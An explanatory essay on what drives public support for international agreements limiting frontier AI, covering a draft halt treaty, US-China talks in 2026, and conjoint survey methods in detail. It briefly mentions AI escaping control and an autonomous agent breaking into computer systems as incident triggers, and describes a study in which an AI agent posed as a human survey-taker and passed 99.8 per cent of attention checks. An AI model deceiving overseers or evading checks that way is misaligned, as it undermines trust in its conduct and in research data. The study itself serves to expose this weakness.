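# What drives public support for international agreements on frontier AI development

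## What an AI agreement would ask of states and how voters come into it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China do most of the work of building them, and during 2026 the two governments widened their talks on how to handle the dangers together. Proposals for international agreements range from an emergency hotline to a worldwide halt on building stronger systems. The more demanding proposals would require a country to give up something its citizens may value, such as a technological lead or full control over its own data centres, so an elected government has to consider what voters think of that.

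Political scientists study such reactions largely with survey experiments. They show respondents different texts or options at random, so that they can attribute differences in the answers to what respondents were shown. Only a few of these experiments deal with frontier AI agreements. The rest of the evidence comes from related subjects, chiefly climate, trade and arms control, and may not apply to AI.

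### From a hotline to a halt

The least demanding kind of agreement commits governments only to talking. They exchange views on risks and perhaps open a channel for warning each other when an AI system does something dangerous. Neither side has to stop doing anything, although a warning may reveal facts that a government or company would rather keep private.

Shared standards require more of states. Two countries might agree on how developers should test a model before release, and each would have to make its own companies comply. Limits on training go further, because they stop some companies from building systems they otherwise would. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) proposes combining standards with limits. The United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing would set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy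 Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Members would agree on ceilings on computation, which each country would make law, and systems somewhat below the ceiling would have to meet common standards. Countries that stayed out would lose access to high-end chips, and members could get technical help.

The most demanding agreement is a halt, in which states stop all work towards more capable general AI systems until they judge it safe to resume.

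### What one draft treaty contains

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out a halt as treaty text, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share that forecast, because it shows what a strict agreement would involve.

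The agreement's central term is a cap on training, the computing process that sets a model's internal parameters, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, data and plans beforehand and get written approval from both United States and Chinese inspectors, who would be on site. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. The upper limit is lower than what strong models of 2025 used, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they limit the amount of arithmetic instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

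A cap of this kind works only if governments know where the chips are. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would therefore have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. This threshold is based on the training limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Running at a realistic half of their top speed, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one only after two years. A small undeclared cluster could therefore exceed the lower limit, but using one to exceed the upper limit would be impractical. States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would also have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

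The draft's most unusual term would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better algorithms. At that rate, after four years a developer could stay under a fixed cap and still achieve what takes 81 (3^4) times that much computation today. Governments would check compliance with the ban through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

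An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the arrangement, and each member would hold a veto. The parties could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to actively disrupting a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, costs to industry and financial markets, a risk that inspections leak secrets, some risk of authoritarian misuse, and the end of the American lead. The approval rule may be the most vivid concession for an American voter, because a Chinese official could block a US company's mid-sized training run on US soil by refusing to sign. American officials would have the same power over Chinese companies.

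Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for lifting the limits, though they suggest some, such as a record of years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found little guidance on this question in eight earlier treaties or treaty families. None of them sets criteria for deciding when its goal has been met, and they mostly regulate how a state may leave early.

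Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new international organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, and Finke wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts building. Conditions that are easy to check tend to be poor measures of the danger. A fixed date is easy to check, for example, but companies can spend the wait preparing to speed up development as soon as the limits end. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but a government that disagreed with the panel would feel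 that it had lost control of its own policy. Duration and exit rules therefore matter alongside the limits themselves, and voters might well treat a five-year cap and an open-ended one as different proposals.

### Where diplomacy stands

Actual diplomacy is still near the bottom of this range. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and both governments announced further dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official texts, compared in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House writes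 "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where Beijing writes "AI".

Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he expected one trigger to be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and that the two would then need a common threshold. So even a hotline may require some domestic regulation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the same report that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the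 two countries allow.

The agenda widened a little in November. Before a further summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.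 The same article cites a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The most recent step is the vaguest so far. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. The announcement is also in tension with remarks in Shenzhen days earlier, reported by VOA, that opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit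 in Miami in December. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced a limit on training, an inspection of chips or a restriction on research.

### Two tables at once

None of the steps so far needed a vote in any legislature, but a training cap probably would. The standard account of what happens then is political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with the foreign government and must also win over legislators, interest groups and voters at home. Putnam calls the full set of deals that the domestic side would ratify in a yes-or-no vote its "win-set". A deal can last only if it falls inside the win-sets of both countries.

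A country's win-set is the range of agreements it could ratify at home. When win-sets are small, they may not overlap, and a leader may then sign in good faith and fail to deliver, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. But a small win-set can also help a leader in international negotiations. A president who can credibly say that the Senate would never accept a certain clause has a reason to hold out for a better one. Research on which terms the public likes is therefore a rough guide to which agreements fall within the win-set. It is only rough because politicians formally ratify agreements, and in China those politicians don't face competitive elections.

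In the United States, the size of the win-set depends on the legal route. A constitutional treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block it even when all 100 vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed in 1999 by 48 votes to 51, and the New START nuclear treaty passed in 2010 by 71 to 26. A president can instead submit an agreement to both houses of Congress, where it needs only ordinary majorities. The North American Free Trade Agreement took this route in 1993 and passed the Senate by 61 to 38, short of the two thirds a treaty would have needed.

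The president can also act alone, through an executive agreement. Barack Obama brought the country into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden took it back in, and Trump took it out again. When a president bypasses the Senate, voters can therefore still influence the country's participation through the next presidential election. The president may also still need Congress, because a cap on training has to bind private companies. Scher and colleagues note that Congress had to pass a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms.

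Leaders may also anticipate how voters will react to an agreement, though the evidence is only suggestive. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen said that a farm deal with China could help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections. An AI agreement has no beneficiaries as obvious as farmers, but it does have advocates. VOA quoted Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

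Many scholars doubt that public opinion constrains foreign policy much. Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page, in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005), used surveys from 1974 to 2002 to compare the views of American officials with those of business leaders, labour leaders, experts and the general public. Officials' views followed those of internationally minded business leaders most closely, then those of experts. The public had considerably less effect, except under particular conditions. This is a serious concern for frontier AI, because a few very large companies have a direct stake in the terms of any agreement.

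Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a different result in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020). They gave current and former members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical crisis and varied at random whether the public favoured using force. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected to suffer politically if they went against public opinion. Because of the random variation, this study probably isolates the effect of opinion better than the surveys Jacobs and Page used, in which officials, experts and business leaders may all have been reacting to the same events. But the Israeli politicians' choices were hypothetical and involved no lobbying. Neither study is about AI, but together they suggest that voters will have little effect on a hotline and could matter a good deal for a demanding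 agreement that needs votes in Congress and has to last beyond the term of the president who signs it.

### Polls and survey experiments

Finke considers public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom, and notes that data for most other countries are sparse. That judgement rests on ordinary polls, which estimate the level of support by asking everyone in a sample the same question and reporting the share who agree. The estimate depends on how the question is worded. In an early demonstration from 1941, Donald Rugg reported a 21-point difference between two wordings of the same policy. He found that 54 per cent of Americans thought the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75 per cent of a comparable group thought it should not "allow" them.

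Rugg could see the effect because different people had received different wordings, and a survey experiment works the same way. Suppose 2,000 people read about an AI treaty, and 1,000 of them, chosen at random, read a version with international inspections. Support is 58 per cent with inspections and 51 per cent without. Random assignment made the two groups alike, on average, in party, age, trust in China and everything else, so the 7-point difference estimates how much the inspections added to support. An ordinary poll cannot provide this estimate, because even if it showed that people who like inspections also like the treaty, both attitudes could come from a general fondness for international cooperation.

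Splitting a sample to compare two versions of a treaty makes the estimates less precise. A poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 2 points, whereas the difference between two groups of 1,000 has a margin of about 4.4 points, so detecting small effects requires large samples. The levels of support can also change as easily as in any poll. The 58 per cent would shift if the treaty were described differently, and nobody in the survey has yet heard an opponent's campaign against it. A treaty like the draft by Scher and colleagues also has a dozen terms, far too many to test in pairs, so researchers often use conjoint experiments, which vary many terms at random at once.

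## How conjoint experiments measure support for a package of terms

Market researchers developed conjoint analysis in the early 1970s to find out which features of a product buyers cared about. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) set out the version that most political scientists now use. The paper addresses a problem with ordinary survey experiments, in which one change to a text can alter several beliefs at once. For example, respondents who read that the United Nations leads an AI agreement may assume that most countries have joined it, so researchers can't tell whether respondents like the leadership or the broad membership. A conjoint experiment states both who leads the agreement and how many countries have joined, and varies the two independently.

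### From a list of terms to a set of answers

A researcher first chooses the attributes, which are the features of the agreement that will vary, and the levels each attribute can take. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a six-country study by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, used four attributes. The number of participating countries had four levels, ranging from 40 to 160. The proposal could be written by the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. Enforcement could be global, multilateral, domestic or absent. The agreement could focus on any of six subjects, such as autonomous weapons or user data. These attributes make 480 possible agreements.

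The number of attributes is a compromise between covering the many terms of a real treaty and limiting how much respondents have to read. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used only three attributes with two levels each, or eight combinations, so that people could compare proposals easily. Hainmueller and colleagues used eight attributes in a study of imaginary presidential candidates. This made 186,624 possible candidates, of whom their 311 respondents rated only 3,466. Leaving most combinations unrated matters little when the aim is to estimate the average effect of one attribute, because every candidate with military service adds to the estimate for military service, whatever their other attributes.

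A computer then draws a level of each attribute at random for each package. Researchers sometimes exclude combinations that make no sense, and the experiment then provides no evidence about them. In a study of immigration, Hainmueller and Hopkins excluded profiles of doctors with less than two years of college. A similar rule in an AI study might exclude agreements with heavy fines but no enforcement.

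Respondents see two packages side by side in a table, with a row for each attribute. They pick the one they prefer, which researchers call a forced choice because "neither" is not an option, and they usually rate each package separately as well. They typically do this for five or six pairs. Pooling the answers makes sense only if people's judgment of a package doesn't depend on the pairs they saw earlier or on which side of the table it appears. Researchers can check both conditions by comparing answers for the first pair with those for later pairs, and answers for left-hand packages with those for right-hand ones.

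The analysis is mostly averaging, but the margins of error must account for each respondent judging several packages. Someone who favours inspections in one pair will probably favour them in the next, so ten packages judged by one person provide less information than ten packages judged by ten people. The two judgements within a pair are also linked, because choosing one package means rejecting the other. Researchers therefore treat all the answers from one respondent as a cluster when they calculate the uncertainty. If 400 respondents each judge ten packages, treating the 4,000 judgements as if they came from 4,000 people would usually overstate the precision of the results.

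### An invented treaty, worked by hand

Suppose an AI treaty has only two attributes, whether it includes international inspections of data centres and whether it lasts five years or indefinitely. In an invented survey, 400 respondents each choose between two packages five times, which makes 2,000 choices and 4,000 packages shown.

| Package (invented data) | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen |
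|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections, five years | 1,000 | 630 | 0.63 |
| Inspections, open-ended | 1,000 | 490 | 0.49 |
| No inspections, five years | 1,000 | 470 | 0.47 |
| No inspections, open-ended | 1,000 | 410 | 0.41 |

The marginal mean of a level is the share of packages containing it that respondents chose:

MM(a) = (packages with level a that respondents chose) ÷ (packages with level a that respondents saw)

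For inspections this is (630 + 490) ÷ 2,000 = 0.56, and for no inspections it is (470 + 410) ÷ 2,000 = 0.44. The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the probability of choosing a package when one attribute moves from a baseline level b to another level a. Hainmueller and colleagues define it as a weighted average over everything else in the comparison:

AMCE(a, b) = Σ p(t, s) × [P(a, t, s) − P(b, t, s)]

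Here t is the package's other terms, s is the rival package, and p(t, s) is how often that combination occurs. P(a, t, s) is the probability that a respondent chooses a package with level a and other terms t over rival s. When the computer draws every attribute independently, the formula reduces to MM(a) − MM(b). In the invented data, the AMCE of inspections is 0.56 − 0.44, or 12 percentage points.

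That effect varies with how long the treaty lasts. Inspections raise the share chosen by 16 points when the treaty lasts five years (from 0.47 to 0.63) but by only 8 points when it is open-ended (from 0.41 to 0.49). Political scientists call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one term depends on another. The AMCE averages the two effects, so it depends on how often each kind of treaty appears in the experiment. If nine in ten realistic treaties were open-ended, a better estimate would be 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 16, or about 9 points, assuming the rival packages stayed the same. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend giving all combinations equal weight unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise. The political scientist Kosuke Imai is stricter, warning researchers in his conference slides on the method, *Discussion* (2020), "Do not use uniform distributions without justification!"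 His advice suits AI agreements well, because some terms in an experiment may have almost no chance of surviving negotiations between Washington and Beijing.

Marginal means and AMCEs come from the same data, but they can give different impressions of how groups of people differ. Suppose that Democrats choose packages with no enforcement, national enforcement and international enforcement 40, 52 and 58 per cent of the time, and that Republicans choose them 48, 52 and 50 per cent of the time. Both groups choose packages with national enforcement equally often, but with no enforcement as the baseline, the AMCE of national enforcement is 12 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans. Democrats seem much keener on national enforcement only because they dislike the baseline more. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this problem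 in published articles and showed that a different baseline can change the size and even the sign of a difference between groups. They recommend comparing marginal means instead, as Lundgren and Tallberg do when they compare countries.

### Why 0.56 is not 56 per cent approval

A marginal mean of 0.56 for inspections means only that a treaty with inspections tends to do better than a treaty drawn at random, not that 56 per cent of people would accept one. In a forced choice, respondents choose one package out of every two, so the average over all packages is 0.5 whatever they think of AI treaties. Even if all 400 respondents in the example hated every possible treaty, they would still have to pick the less bad one each time, and they could produce exactly the same table.

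Ratings provide some of the missing information, because respondents can give both packages a low score or both a high one. In Lundgren and Tallberg's results, some options lost out in the forced choices, but respondents still rated them above the midpoint of a seven-point scale on average. The choices alone might have suggested that the public rejected those options. However, the proposals were broad approaches to regulating AI, and none of them required a country to accept something as demanding as a cap on training.

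The same limitation applies when respondents choose what to prohibit. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, the political scientist Sönke Ehret (2022) showed respondents pairs of algorithms and asked which of the two they would prohibit. They had to pick exactly one, even if they wanted to ban both or neither. Ehret therefore also asked them to rate their approval of each algorithm on a seven-point scale. The choices reveal which features make an algorithm more objectionable, but only the ratings can indicate how many algorithms people would like to ban.

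Ratings also have problems. People may use the scale differently, especially across countries, so one person's 5 out of 7 may express the same view as another's 6. Respondents also usually rate two packages just after choosing between them, so they may adjust the scores to justify the choice, as Hainmueller and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, an average rating is not the share of people in favour. An average of 4 could mean that everyone is neutral, or that half the respondents strongly support the agreement and half strongly oppose it. Researchers can avoid this last problem by reporting how many respondents rate a package above the midpoint.

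Another solution is to add "no agreement" as a third option. This is closer to a ratification vote, in which the alternative to the finished text is no treaty, so it suits research on Putnam's win-sets. If 35 per cent of respondents picked the first treaty, 25 per cent the second and 40 per cent neither, the first treaty would beat the second, but it might not have majority support, since some people who chose the second might prefer no agreement to the first. A researcher studying ratification would do better to offer a single package against no agreement.

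The third option, no agreement, also needs a description. Some respondents may take it to mean that AI companies continue much as they do now, and others that the United States and China race to build systems that neither can control. These respondents would be comparing the proposed agreements with different alternatives. A researcher can give everyone the same description or vary it at random, but any estimate of acceptance will depend on the description to some extent.

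### When the average and the majority disagree

Even for comparisons between agreements, the AMCE does not show which terms most people prefer. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that it can be positive for a term that most people like less than the alternative, because it reflects how strongly people feel as well as which term they prefer.

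An invented example with three voters shows how this happens. A treaty may or may not have inspections, and it lasts five years, ten years or indefinitely, so there are six possible treaties. Voters 1 and 2 care mainly about duration and mildly dislike inspections. Voter 3 cares mainly about inspections and wants them.

| Rank | Voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five years, no inspections | Five years, inspections |
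| 2 | Five years, inspections | Ten years, inspections |
| 3 | Ten years, no inspections | Open-ended, inspections |
| 4 | Ten years, inspections | Five years, no inspections |
| 5 | Open-ended, no inspections | Ten years, no inspections |
| 6 | Open-ended, inspections | Open-ended, no inspections |

Suppose each treaty faces each of the other five once, and every voter chooses the treaty they rank higher. For voter 1, the treaties with inspections win 4, 2 and 0 contests, or 6 in total, and those without inspections win 5, 3 and 1, or 9 in total. Voter 2's totals are the same. For voter 3, the treaties with inspections win 5, 4 and 3 contests, or 12 in total, and those without win 3. Across the three voters, treaties with inspections win 24 times out of 45 and those without win 21 times out of 45. The AMCE of inspections is therefore 3 ÷ 45, or about +7 points, although two of the three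 voters would remove inspections from any treaty.

An example from Abramson and colleagues, which Imai reproduces, has five voters and four candidates. Three voters care most about party and slightly prefer men, while the other two care most about gender and prefer women. A majority prefers the man to the woman within either party, but the AMCE of being male is −1/15, or about −7 percentage points, which is the opposite sign from the majority's preference.

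They also provide a method for working out how many people could prefer a given feature, which the treaty example illustrates. If each voter either likes or dislikes inspections whatever the duration, someone who cares about them least, like voters 1 and 2, contributes an effect of 20 points in one direction or the other, and someone who cares most, like voter 3, contributes 60. An average of +7 points could then come from a third of voters who like inspections intensely and two thirds who dislike them mildly, or from five sixths who like them mildly and one sixth who dislike them intensely. More attributes widen the range of possible support. If the other terms could combine in 240 ways instead of three, the same average would be compatible with any level of support from about 14 to 100 per cent.

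Kirk Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE was never meant to measure majority preference. They interpret it as a feature's average effect on a candidate's vote share, which should reflect strength of feeling because voters choose between whole candidates. The same can be true of treaties. Most Americans might prefer a treaty secretariat in New York to one in Geneva, but hardly anyone would change their vote over it. If Americans were asked only about the secretariat, a large majority would choose New York, but the AMCE would be close to zero and would better reflect the political consequences.

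Imai concluded that the two sides agreed about what the average marginal component effect (AMCE) measures and disagreed only about how useful it is for studying elections. Researchers could instead estimate how many voters prefer a feature, or how often a candidate with that feature would win, but both estimates require a model of voters' preferences as well as random assignment.

If voters judge an AI treaty as a whole, the AMCE is a reasonable guide to which terms help it, although Bansak and his co-authors' interpretation in terms of vote shares assumes a contest between two packages, not between a treaty and no treaty. But opponents may pick out a single term, such as a Chinese official's power to block an American training run, and senators may demand its removal in exchange for their votes. Majority opinion on that term then matters much more, and a positive AMCE is weak evidence of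 it. A survey can measure that opinion inexpensively by adding a separate question about the term.

### Predicting support for a whole agreement

A government negotiates a complete text, so it will want to know how much support a particular combination of terms would get. The simplest prediction starts from the average support for a package and adds or subtracts the contribution of each term. In the first invented example, support is 6 points above the average of 0.50 for treaties with inspections and 5 points above it for those with a five-year duration. The predicted share for a treaty with both is therefore 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.61. The actual share in the table is 0.63, because the two terms together add more support than the sum of their separate contributions.

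When there are four packages, each appears 1,000 times, so researchers can measure support for each one directly. With 480, each appears far less often, and with 186,624 most never appear. Researchers then have to predict support by assuming that the effects of the terms mostly add up, or by including some interactions in the model. Imai suggests in a set of slides that researchers can usually ignore interactions among three or more attributes at typical sample sizes. Ehret, with 932 respondents and seven attributes, used this kind of approach to predict how often people in different countries would choose to prohibit particular combinations of features.

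As with the marginal mean, a prediction of 0.61 from forced choices does not mean 61 per cent approval. Predicting acceptance requires ratings or a "no agreement" option. Suppose respondents approve of 46 per cent of all packages, and approval is 5 points above that average for packages with inspections and 3 points above it for those with a five-year term. The predicted approval for a package with both is 54 per cent. Negotiators need this kind of number, but each estimate behind it has some error, and the errors accumulate as more terms are added. Picking the most popular package out of hundreds adds a further bias, because the experiment is likely to have overestimated that package's popularity by chance.

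The prediction also covers only the terms the researcher included, and four attributes cannot capture a treaty as detailed as Scher and colleagues' draft. Respondents may make their own assumptions about the missing terms, and a term that looks popular in a short table could lose support once people learn what comes with it.

### Comparing survey choices with real votes

Choices between hypothetical treaties have no consequences, so people might choose differently when the decision is real. The best test of this comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities held referendums until 2003 on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received an official leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used these votes as a benchmark for a survey.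 They asked a representative sample of the same population about hypothetical applicants who varied in characteristics such as country of origin, education and command of the local language. If the method works, each characteristic should have about the same effect in the survey as it had in the referendums.

The study also compared five survey designs. Some respondents read a short written description of one or two applicants, and others saw the same information in a table. A final group had to choose between the two applicants in the table. The most accurate design was a conjoint table with two applicants side by side, whose estimates were on average within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. Respondents who see two applicants together may pay closer attention to their differences.

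The Swiss result is strong evidence that survey choices can reveal what drives real ones, since the votes were secret and had serious consequences. But the conditions favoured the method, because Swiss voters received much the same facts as the survey respondents, in a similar form, and had decided many such cases before. A vote on an AI treaty would follow months of argument by parties, companies and foreign governments about a technology that most people know only as users. The study also compared the effects of applicants' characteristics, and estimating those effects well would not guarantee an accurate prediction of how many applicants voters accept. For AI, the result therefore supports conclusions about which terms raise or lower support more than forecasts of a ratification vote.

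### Inconsistent answers

Respondents do not always choose the same package when they see the same pair twice. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new American samples, including one on climate agreements. After five pairs, they showed each respondent the first pair again with the left and right packages swapped. Respondents chose the same package only about 77 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answers. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing that a question had been repeated.

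Carelessness explains only a little of this, because Clayton and colleagues had already removed people who failed an attention check. The task itself is hard. In a separate survey, they asked people the same questions twice, about a week apart, and 80 per cent of conjoint choices stayed the same, compared with 87 to 97 per cent of answers to ordinary questions on party and policy.

Inconsistent answers make the estimates too small. Suppose that a person has a definite preference in each pair but gives the wrong answer with probability τ (the Greek letter tau). Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

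R = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

With R = 0.77, τ is about 0.13, so roughly one answer in eight is the reverse of what the person prefers. These errors pull every marginal mean towards 0.5 and multiply every AMCE by 1 − 2τ, which is about 0.73 here. To correct for this, a researcher divides the observed AMCE by 0.73. The 12-point effect of inspections in the invented treaty would become about 16 points, and the marginal mean of 0.56 would become 0.58.

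The correction never changes the sign of an overall effect, but it can change a comparison between groups. Suppose an effect is 10 points among people who are consistent 80 per cent of the time and 9 points among those who are consistent 70 per cent. After correction, the effects are about 13 and 14 points, so the second group appears to respond more strongly. This could matter in studies of several countries, where one sample may contain more people who rush through the survey for money.

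The formula assumes that everyone has a definite preference. But someone who finds two AI treaties equally good, or who has never thought about the subject, can choose differently the second time without making a mistake. The corrected estimates may therefore describe firmer opinions than people hold. For a subject as unfamiliar as inspections of computing clusters, it seems sensible to report both the corrected and uncorrected estimates.

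Average effects are much more stable than individuals' choices. Clayton and colleagues re-estimated all 170 AMCEs in the eight original studies, and the median within-study correlation between the old and new results was 0.9. This suggests that repeating a well-run conjoint experiment with similar people soon afterwards will usually produce similar results. A high correlation does not rule out an error that affects every sample in the same way.

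### Automated answers in online panels

AI itself could cause one such error. Most conjoint experiments recruit people through commercial online panels, which pay members small sums to answer surveys, and some members could have a chatbot answer for them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as a person with a consistent background. It passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks he gave it. He also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

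Westwood showed that automated answers are possible and cheap, but he did not measure how common they are. His calculation about polls is also less alarming for conjoint experiments, because the polls were close and a few answers can reverse a narrow lead. If 5 per cent of respondents in the earlier invented example were machines choosing at random, the 12-point effect would shrink to 11.4 points. If the machines always chose the treaty with inspections when only one of the two had them, their own AMCE would be 50 points and the overall estimate would rise to 13.9. If they always chose the treaty without inspections, the overall estimate would fall to 8.9. Contamination on this scale could easily produce or hide a difference of 2 or 3 points, but it would not create a large effect.

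Repeating a question would not reveal automated answers either, since a machine can give the same answer every time, making the sample look more reliable than it is. Researchers can protect a survey better by recruiting people offline, for example by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, and by verifying that each account belongs to a real person. Both are expensive, particularly for studies in several countries. Gallego and colleagues surveyed 45,135 people online in the summer of 2024, and Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 through a commercial firm in December 2025, a month after Westwood's article appeared. Automated answers were easier to produce by the time of the later survey, so its smallest differences deserve somewhat more caution.

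### Candour among Chinese respondents

Gallego and colleagues, Lundgren and Tallberg, and Ehret all included China, where people may hesitate to tell a stranger their political views. Researchers have tried to measure this hesitation with list experiments, in which no one has to say directly whether they agree with a sensitive statement. One group of respondents sees a list of harmless statements and reports how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as one expressing support for the government. If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.6 in the second, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

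Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used list experiments in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019) and found that direct questions overstated Chinese respondents' support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did so in list experiments. List experiments can also understate support, because people who don't count carefully tend to report too few items.

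*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex, 2021) looks for self-censorship differently, by checking how often people skip sensitive questions. In many authoritarian countries, people skipped questions about the regime no more often than people in democracies did. But self-censorship was higher in countries with no electoral competition for the top office, including China. The combined evidence suggests that direct questions overstate support for the Chinese government, though by how much is uncertain.

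None of these studies asked about AI. Most Chinese respondents probably see little risk in saying whether an agreement should cover user data or job losses. A conjoint table also gives them some cover because, as Hainmueller and colleagues point out, people who see several attributes always have more than one possible reason for a choice. For example, a respondent who rejects a package that China wrote may have disliked its weak enforcement. But a nervous respondent can still avoid risk by always choosing the package that China leads. Answers are therefore most at risk of being insincere on questions where Beijing has a known position. These include who should lead an agreement and whether to cooperate with the United States, which are also the questions an American negotiator would most want answered.

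Chinese samples may differ from the population in other ways too. Ehret recruited respondents in China through Microworkers, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and had no data on their age, sex or income. Lundgren and Tallberg set quotas to match the population by age, gender and education, so their sample is better in this respect. Quotas can't correct for respondents' caution, though, so a high average rating from China is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for an AI agreement than the same rating from Germany. Comparisons between terms within the Chinese sample are more reliable, as long as the government has not taken a side on those terms.

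## Which terms people choose in studies of AI agreements

Two conjoint experiments come closest to asking people what they want from an international agreement on AI. Gallego and colleagues asked how many countries should join such an agreement, who should write it, who should enforce it and what it should cover. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI regulation more generally, including whether countries should make rules separately or together. Neither study mentions a limit on building stronger systems.

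### Participation, leadership and enforcement

Gallego and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China, which together account for over three quarters of global investment in AI development. Their conference slides show the results in charts, without a table of estimates. The scales on the charts for individual countries run from about 0.40 to 0.55, so the most and least popular versions of a term probably differ by about 15 percentage points at most.

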